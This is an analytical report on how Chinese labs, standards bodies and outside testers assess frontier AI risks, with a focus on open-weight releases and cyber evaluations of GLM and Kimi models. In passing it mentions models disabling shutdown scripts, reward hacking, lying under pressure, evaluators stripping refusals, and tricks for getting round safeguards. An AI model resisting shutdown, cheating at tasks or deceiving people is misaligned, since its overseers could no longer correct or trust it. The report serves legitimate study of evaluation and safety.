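A developer that wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon would start with a threat, such as a small group that has a laboratory but lacks expertise. It would then ask which missing skill is stopping the group and whether the model could supply it. A model crosses one of the framework's biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread.

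The developer then needs tests to show how close the model is to that line. The 2025 framework prescribes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. The laboratory also checks whether a model can find the fault in an experimental procedure. People who follow published instructions often get stuck when an experiment fails, so this ability may matter more than factual knowledge.

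The developer then uses the results to place the model in a zone. A model in the green zone can go ahead with standard precautions. If the model is in the yellow zone and runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can check customers' identities, filter questions and answers, and restrict where people use the model. If the model is in the red zone, the developer should hold it back, reduce the risk (perhaps by retraining it without the dangerous material), and repeat the tests.

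The hardest part is deciding which risk zone a model's score puts it in. The red line describes a real-world outcome, while the benchmarks measure answers to questions. A model could score very well without enabling anyone to grow a pathogen, or get a mediocre score and still give a particular group the one piece of advice it needs. Experts therefore have to use their judgement, and two careful teams could disagree.

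In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the first version of the framework to a range of leading models. No model crossed a red line in any of the seven areas, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The report acknowledges that limits in its methods may have affected its accuracy, and the laboratory plans to keep refining the tests with outside partners.

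### What changes when the weights are public

The Shanghai framework relies on controls that a developer loses once it publishes a model's weights. Concordia AI addressed this in November 2026 in a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with Zhipu, the developer known abroad as Z.ai. The document keeps the red and yellow lines but changes the consequences of crossing them. Its rules apply only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the world's leading models.

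| Zone | Model that stays on the developer's servers | Model whose weights the developer wants to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Publish the weights, provided the risk stays acceptable even after someone strips out the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm |
| Yellow | Identity checks, filters and oversight of use | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers or approved users, or offer the model as a service while evaluating the release of its weights |
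| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

If a model is found to be in the red zone only after its weights are public, others have to respond, such as the operators of websites that host copies and the people who defend the systems at risk.

Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a given ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. They ask developers to consider together where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors outweigh the fourth. Tse and colleagues offer no formula and call for a holistic judgement.

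The fourth factor is hard to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model could be safe enough for a society with good defences and too dangerous for one without them, but published weights are available to every country at once. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared countries, which could rule out many releases. Tse and colleagues do not settle whose resilience should count.

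The treatment of potential attackers is more convincing. It distinguishes ordinary users, skilled individual developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to those of a model developer. Modifying and running the largest models takes money and expertise, but a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Ordinary users then don't have to modify the model themselves, although they still need machines that can run it. This partly answers the Zhipu engineer who told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to be a threat.

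The recommended tests therefore have a developer attack its own model before release by retraining it for harmful tasks, editing its weights and removing its refusals, and then measure what it can do. Outside auditors should get full access to the weights so they can do the same. The developer should also estimate the "safety gap", the difference between the model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards. According to research that Tse and colleagues cite, this gap grows with model size, so a developer should consider it before training starts.

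Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare an open model with what is already available. Open models more capable than the best closed systems would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. Those about as capable would go through standardised tests, and those well below would need only simple tests. This is sensible for a single release, because publishing an ability that anyone can already get adds little danger. Over a series of releases, though, each developer could compare its model with the previous one and say that it adds almost no danger. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and ask developers to review the overall trend from time to time, but they don't set a limit on the total increase.

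Some safeguards may still work after a model is published. According to the document, removing dangerous material before training appears to be one of the most durable defences. This supports the advice that TC260 gave in 2025. A user can still give the model the missing information later, for instance by connecting it to a document library. Training a finished model to forget dangerous material has worked less well. Researchers have reversed the effects of some of the best methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

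The document is less convincing when it excludes loss of control from the risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. TC260's latest framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, and a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. The omission may matter little in practice, because the red lines carried over from the Shanghai framework still cover loss of control.

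### Tracking risk across developers

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from many companies and follows them over time, whereas the Shanghai framework helps a developer decide what to do with one model. The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas of risk: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

The platform gives each model a Risk Index in each area. The index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold, so it can rise when a model becomes more capable or more willing to help with something harmful. One of the tests for loss of control is MASK, which checks whether a model lies when pressured to.

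*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, found that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. This measure tracks only the riskiest model so far, so it can never fall. It is useful for assessing the worst model available, but it does not show whether the typical model became more dangerous.

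OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices, although they were among the most capable in the world. Safeguards must therefore have a large effect on the index. The indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose sharply and then fell, including in cyber offence. The newer models from these developers probably refused more harmful requests, since they are unlikely to have become worse at programming.

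That kind of improvement is less reassuring in an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals. An index that treats the safeguards of open and closed models alike would rate an open model and a closed one equally risky if they had the same abilities and refused the same share of dangerous requests. To compare them fairly, the index would have to discount the open model's safeguards heavily.

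This also affects how to read the platform's report on the first quarter of 2026. Concordia AI published it on 29 May and concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This is plausible, because a developer can collect examples of dangerous requests and train a model to decline them, but it is harder to train a model to be honest when nobody is checking. For open-weight models, however, the improvement is in safeguards that users can remove.

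On 19 July Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This need not contradict the May finding, since capability can grow faster than safeguards improve. But the rise is far larger than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report, and part of it could come from the new version if Concordia AI changed the tests or the scoring. Scoring older models again on version 2.0 would show how much of the rise, if any, came from such changes.

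### CAICT's tests of coding models

In November 2025, CAICT published the full results of its security tests on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The tests covered ordinary faults, such as incorrect code, and misuse, such as writing malware. *AI Safety in China #24* gives the main results for each type of task.

| Task | What CAICT found |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
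| Writing code from a description, when the user tries to trick the model | Models refused less than 40% of advanced attacks |
| Rewriting existing code | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

Of the 15 models, CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium and three as low, and called the risk of the remaining one controllable. The results cover Chinese open models from three of the country's best-known developers. Since CAICT belongs to MIIT, officials responsible for promoting the industry had ready access to the results.

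CAICT tested whether a model would give attack code to someone who asked for it, while the Shanghai laboratory tested whether models could carry out attacks, which is much harder. This difference explains why CAICT's results seem to conflict with the laboratory's finding, four months earlier, that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. PACEbench, a benchmark from the laboratory and two partners, placed seven leading models in networks with several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. The models managed some simple break-ins but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall.

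PACEbench concluded in 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion looked outdated by the summer of 2026, when American developers were reporting that their models had broken into real outside systems and Concordia AI's indices had risen severalfold.

CAICT's percentages also have no baseline. A non-expert might have found similar code through a search engine or another model, in which case the tested models added little, or might have found nothing close to it without them. Without a comparison group, the 32.7% measures how often the models' safeguards failed but not how much easier the models made an attack. The tests also left the safeguards in place, so someone who removed the models' refusals first would probably get attack code more often.

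CAICT's accompanying 58-page safety report did not cover biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed such risks. CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, which favours existing problems, such as malware written by a coding model, over less established ones, such as an engineered pathogen.

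### The limits of testing open-weight models

Public benchmarks cost little to run and anyone can repeat the tests, so they are a reasonable choice for a consultancy comparing 15 developers. But developers can read the questions too. If a benchmark ends up in a model's training data, the model may appear more capable than it is. A developer can also train a model to refuse the known harmful prompts, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. New tests help for a while, and Chinese institutes keep producing them. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, presented another benchmark for frontier risks in February 2026. Each new benchmark also makes it harder to compare results between institutes.

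Testing an open-weight model through its developer's online service is a more serious problem, because the service may include filters that the downloaded model lacks and does not let the evaluator change the model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that prompting a model and reading its answers gives only a lower bound on what it could do in the worst case. To learn more, an evaluator has to download the weights and tamper with them. Concordia AI's standard for testing open-weight models is therefore higher than a prompt-based comparison of many developers can meet.

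Even when evaluators test a model by trying to remove its safeguards, some uncertainty remains, because an attacker may later find a better method than the one they tried. CFG also points to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety while adapting it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the damage. A Chinese company that fine-tunes a published model could therefore unknowingly offer the public a less safe version, even if the original developer had tested the model carefully.

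Once a model's weights are public, anyone can test it without the developer's permission, so CAICT could examine models from three companies side by side. But tests after release come too late to affect the release, and any earlier test depends on the developer's cooperation.

Developers' cooperation has been uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a set of grades from an American campaign group, noted that Zhipu had disclosed more about how it assesses risk, but found that outside reviews of leading models across the industry were "far from independent". For the next edition, five of the nine companies filled in the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral did not respond. A company may ignore a survey from a foreign campaign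 group and still cooperate with evaluators at home, so this is only weak evidence about evaluators' access in China. It does show that an outside body can do little when a company declines to take part.

Concordia AI rates leading models, earns consulting fees from companies it doesn't name, and has now written release guidance with Zhipu, a major developer. Working with Zhipu probably made the guidance more practical, but it also gives Concordia AI a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models an independent evaluator should be free to criticise.

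### Who uses the thresholds?

Zhipu is the developer closest to adopting the thresholds. Three of its staff helped write the open-weight framework, which cites the company's delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 as an example of good practice. But the framework does not commit Zhipu to applying the red and yellow lines to its next model, and the GLM-5.3 release came three months before the framework. Zhipu may have been following ideas it was already discussing with Concordia AI, or the framework may describe what the company had decided to do anyway.

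According to the publication list on Zhou Bowen's university web page, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the technical report by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), which applied the first version of the Shanghai framework. The list doesn't name the institutions, so the claim is hard to check. Adopting the report's test methods would also be a much smaller step than agreeing to stop a release at a red line.

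No Chinese regulator is known to have adopted the thresholds. The CAC's binding rules contain no red or yellow lines for frontier risks, and the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 mostly concern content. But Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so the laboratory has a direct way to influence standards. The group could turn the recommended tests into a standard fairly easily, since it could specify how to tamper with a model and what to measure afterwards. Agreeing on the thresholds would be harder. A regulator enforcing a red line would need a single conclusion about each model, and Tse and colleagues expect different organisations to reach different conclusions about the same one.

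## What have Chinese developers promised, and have they kept to it?

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through AIIA, the industry alliance whose secretariat CAICT runs. This was seven months before the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their red and yellow lines. The start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, and so did Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant and ByteDance's cloud business. The other signatories were the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories.

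In *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken, but noted that they had no binding enforcement.

### The six commitments

In AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promise to:

- appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams, and manage risks from development through to deployment
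- have experts attack each model to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, before releasing or updating it
- guard training data against poisoning, and protect users' data with encryption and access controls
- monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, test them for ways in, and prepare for security incidents
- tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries
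- study the risks of newer applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the results

The only clause on open-source models is in the first commitment, where companies agree to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The text doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer could satisfy the clause with anything from a warning on its download page to weeks of testing what its model can do after someone has retrained it. Companies also choose their own "realistic safety risk baselines".

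The testing commitment has a similar weakness. For large models, it focuses on testing general reasoning and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital or a bank would want those tests, but a model could pass all of them and still be very useful to someone attacking a power grid.

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and the datasets they used to test safety by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the two American companies handle dangerous capabilities. By one account, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments. Because companies are describing their own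 work, such disclosures are useful mainly if someone checks them.

A revised text came out that same month, on 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which CAICT led, kept the six commitments and added a seventh on international cooperation. The open-source clause barely changed. Its Chinese version is slightly more specific than the English because it asks for corresponding safety measures "when open-sourcing", which ties the duty to the moment of release.

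The drafters rewrote the research commitment more heavily. Companies now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. This brings the commitments closer to covering cyberattacks and weapons, although the text names neither. The drafters also removed the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the closest either version came to mentioning loss of control.

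CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the new text into practice through disclosure, testing and verification. AIIA has also led separate commitments on AI agent safety, which 13 companies signed, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

### How they compare with the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counts Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory at the summit. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025, so others probably joined later. The organisers had approached more Chinese companies, and Singer cautions that those that did not join may still have been interested.

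The table sets the AIIA text beside the Seoul promises as Singer and the business news site PYMNTS describe them.

| Subject | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A named person in charge and specialist teams | Internal structures for the safety of frontier systems |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release, with emphasis on reliability in everyday sectors | Red-teaming to find severe threats |
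| Thresholds | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | Red lines for frontier risks, and a plan for what to do if a model crosses one |
| Stopping | No promise | Avoid models whose risks the company cannot adequately reduce |
| Publication | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks | A safety framework, and each model's abilities and limits |
| Open source | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific line |
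| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises on both | Less detailed |
| Research | Risks of agents and robots | Risks of large models |

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because some of the wording is identical. The most important omission from the Chinese version is any promise to stop. Signatories don't have to identify abilities that would be too dangerous to release, or say what they would do if they found one. Singer suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

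The Seoul red lines are also less strict than they sound, because each company sets its own. But once a company has published its red lines, outsiders can compare its behaviour with them, which they can't do with vague words such as "appropriate" or "realistic".

The Chinese text is better than the Seoul commitments on one point, open-source releases. The Seoul commitments had no specific line on them, although several signatories publish model weights. AIIA at least recognised that these releases need their own measures. That matters more in China, where many leading developers publish their models.

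There is also some precedent for such pledges turning into rules. AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and drew up an earlier self-discipline pledge. According to Singer, those recommendations formed a foundation for the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 might reasonably have expected some of the pledge's ideas to become binding.

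### What the developers have published

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers against the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found published safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba.

DeepSeek and Alibaba had not promised such a framework, since the AIIA text calls only for companies to disclose their safety measures. Zhipu had promised one in Seoul but had still not made it public eighteen months later, which is the clearest case of a Chinese developer failing to keep a promise. Zhipu later wrote guidance on open weights with Concordia AI, but this only partly makes up for the missing framework because it does not commit Zhipu to anything on its own releases.

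Some of the difference between American and Chinese developers is in what they publish rather than what they do, because a published framework can leave unclear how a company makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which of Meta's leaders would make the decisions described in Meta's framework. It also noted that xAI's document does not explain how the company decides whether to deploy a model, and that xAI argues there that the benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies.

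Zhipu also appears to have done more than it has published. It told the institute that 20 to 30 full-time technical staff worked on safety, in teams for evaluation, safety and post-training (the stage at which a developer refines a model's behaviour), but preferred not to disclose exactly what the teams do. It also reported a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator, but not the public, if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. Zhipu's policy implies that it has set a threshold, but outsiders do not know what it is.

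Model reports are a more direct test of the promise to be transparent. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026 and advertised it as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, examined the model after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents. People deciding whether to build on the model therefore could not learn from Zhipu how often it refused dangerous requests.

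Two months later Zhipu was much more open. It warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and postponed publishing the weights, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It also published the model's scores on cyber benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so publishing the scores promoted the model as well as disclosing a risk. Even so, customers and defenders had information they lacked for GLM-5.2.

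Other developers have published parts of their safety work. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, Alibaba issued a report on its alignment measures (training that steers a model towards intended behaviour), red-teaming and content screening. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well by cheating at its task, and on Moonshot's steps to curb cyber offence in Kimi. These reports cover particular techniques, and none gives a general account of when the company would decide against a release.

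ByteDance's new department shows why an organisation chart is weak evidence that a company has kept its promises. The company reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, with the same rank as Douyin, its Chinese short-video app, and Seed, its AI research division. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) traces it to a global data team founded in 2023, and lists its work as finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and evaluating quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department's name and rank appear to fit the first commitment, but none of its reported work involves testing for frontier risks. Clean data does make models safer in some ways, and the department may take on more work.

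### Results from Britain and the United States

Outside testers have concentrated on cyberattacks, where they can measure success fairly objectively. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and published the results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

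The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models when it was released.

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

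In these tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally led it to refuse a task, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code), but AISI could still complete its evaluation.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards more closely, with mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used published tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. A criminal who leaves out the motive would probably get the same help, although so would a security researcher with a good reason to ask.

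GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI had tested, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked the model through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. Zhipu had evidently done some safety work, even though it reported none of these results.

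A second evaluation, by the French non-profit SaferAI, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber and biology tasks, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This fits CAISI's result for building exploits but looks harsher than its results for malicious questions and for biology. The results may differ because the two organisations asked for different things, since models often refuse a blunt question more readily than a technical task. A refusal rate of zero also doesn't mean that the model completed the tasks. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

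The UK and US governments jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot made the model available as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, so the public could read an outside assessment before the planned release date, which is rare for an open-weight model.

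The institutes tested the models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The institutes therefore think it could attack a small and poorly defended company without further human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

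Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Comparing it with the American models needs some care, because the institutes measured what those models could do without the outer filters that ordinary customers face. In an article, DeepLearning.AI interpreted the exploit results as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. That was reasonable for Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 came out only a month later, and Zhipu itself thought that model was capable enough to justify a delay.

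None of these results proves that a company broke the AIIA commitments. The signatories promised to test their models before release, so a company that tests a model, finds weak safeguards and releases it anyway has kept that promise. Moonshot was not among the first signatories. The open-source clause is a better basis for criticism. It calls for "appropriate" measures, which for a model that can build exploits should include reporting how readily it does so. Zhipu did not report this for GLM-5.2.

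CAICT's tests of open-source coding models in November 2025 also produced evidence of weak safeguards. It rated most of the models a medium or high risk, and all of them came from companies that had signed the commitments less than a year before. The commitments, which CAICT had helped to write, gave it no way to penalise the companies.

### The developers' side

Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals, partly because of American export controls. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the analyst Alex Colville argues that Chinese developers use the computing power they have to build models rather than to test them for safety. They have an incentive to do so, because a start-up that falls behind for a few months can lose its customers.

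Limited computing power alone is a weak excuse for skipping basic tests, though. AISI estimated that one full run through its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Building such a network and hiring people who can interpret the results costs far more, and the main shortage may be of skilled staff. Zhipu's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, but the stock market valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could probably raise the money for a larger safety team.

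The law also gives developers a reason to put content tests first. Failing the content tests required for filing can delay a chatbot's launch, but nobody delays a launch because a company has not measured how well its model writes exploits. A manager with a small safety team will therefore assign most of it to the tests the product must pass before it can go on sale. This helps explain why the same model can handle politically sensitive questions carefully but agree to build an exploit.

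It is harder to judge how much safety work goes unpublished. CAICT asked for details that the public may never see, and Zhipu's policy of telling only a regulator suggests that some companies see safety as a matter between themselves and the state. Discretion is reasonable where a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers, but American developers publish summaries with the sensitive parts removed, and Chinese developers could do the same. Colville argues that the opacity of internal testing worsens the safety problems of some Chinese models.

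Zhipu's notification policy also works only if an authority is ready to act on the warning. No agency has to approve the publication of weights, so if officials learned that an open-weight model had exceeded Zhipu's threshold, they would have no set procedure for deciding whether the weights could still go online.

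## How do developers decide when and how to release weights?

Chinese developers don't need official approval to publish a model's weights, so the decision is theirs. Commercial reasons largely determine whether they publish, but safety has begun to affect when they publish and what they leave out. The clearest cases come from two Beijing companies in the second half of 2026. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking, and Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

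### Why give a model away?

The most obvious reason to release weights is adoption. A start-up little known abroad will struggle to sell subscriptions there, but many programmers will try a free download. By 2 September 2026, Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology firm noze. Outside programmers also improve a published model at no cost to its developer. By that date, they had already made compressed versions of GLM-5.3 that need less memory, and one set had been downloaded 74,544 times.

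Open weights also help with distrust of Chinese services, because a company that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send data to China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data. Around the same time, Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their clouds.

Computing power is scarce in China, and a popular service uses some for every question it answers. If the developer releases the weights, users and hosting companies can run the model on their own chips, and the developer can keep more of its chips for training. It loses the revenue from those users, but it may not have had the capacity to serve them.

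Publishing can help with recruitment too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more about culture than commerce, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. Founders tend to describe their choices flatteringly, but public work does give researchers a reputation that secret work cannot.

A developer can still earn money from a model after giving away its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Few customers own machines that can run it, so most will pay someone else to run it. Moonshot, its developer, charges $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model produces.

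A developer that releases its weights risks a larger cloud company hosting the same model more cheaply. Moonshot tries to prevent this through its licence, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains. Most users get the weights free, but a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The earlier Kimi K3 came with similar conditions, according to TechInformed.

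### Why ByteDance and Alibaba hold models back

ByteDance has much less to gain from openness. Its Doubao chatbot already has a huge audience in China, and the company can afford a lot of computing power. It also sells access to the Doubao models through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. If it released their weights, rival clouds could sell the same models and rival apps could build on them. ByteDance doesn't object to open weights in principle, since it released the weights of a smaller model, Seed-OSS, in 2025.

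Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but it offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, two of its largest, only as services. The open models in effect promote the paid ones by attracting programmers who may later become Alibaba Cloud customers.

These reasons would apply even if the models posed no danger. Keeping weights private lets a company keep control over how people use the model, but a company that does so for commercial reasons may release the weights when the market changes. For example, a competitor's strong free model could make a closed one hard to sell. ByteDance's and Alibaba's policies are therefore weak evidence of how either company would treat a model it considered dangerous.

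### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all the improvements in post-training, where it added exercises in finding software flaws. It expected the model to become better at spotting and reasoning about such flaws. According to Zhipu's product page, *GLM-5.3*, the model also began to plan complete multi-step attacks, and this ability grew faster than the company had expected.

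| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Working out how to exploit real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Exploitation tasks completed | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | Exploitation tasks completed | 39 | 130 | 247 |

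All of these figures come from Zhipu's page. The ExploitGym budgets adjust for each model's speed, so they are not actual hours. noze also points out that Zhipu's notes name only three models, all Chinese, that Zhipu itself tested on ExploitGym, so the American scores probably came from elsewhere. Even so, GLM-5.3 scored much higher than GLM-5.2. It improved most on the later stages of an attack, where it still trailed the best closed models.

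Zhipu had also tested its models on real software with several Chinese security teams, which it does not name. After experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects remained, of which Zhipu rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. (Axios made the stronger claim that more than 1,000 were critical or high.) Only 53 were public at launch, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Zhipu kept the rest confidential while it notified the affected projects, which is normal practice but meant that outsiders could check only about 2% of the findings.

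Zhipu said in its announcement, quoted by traeai, that it was "taking a staged approach to release", with selected security partners first evaluating the model "in controlled settings". It planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after running more safety tests and strengthening safeguards.

Reports differ on who could use the model in the meantime. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, while My Big Plunge reports that GLM-5.3 was available from the first day through Zhipu's coding products and paid interface. Both accounts fit KrASIA's report that Zhipu restricted the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, and withheld the weights from everyone. If so, ordinary customers were already using the model for other work, but on servers where Zhipu could monitor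 them.

The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3* (2026), but noze says they were published on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule.

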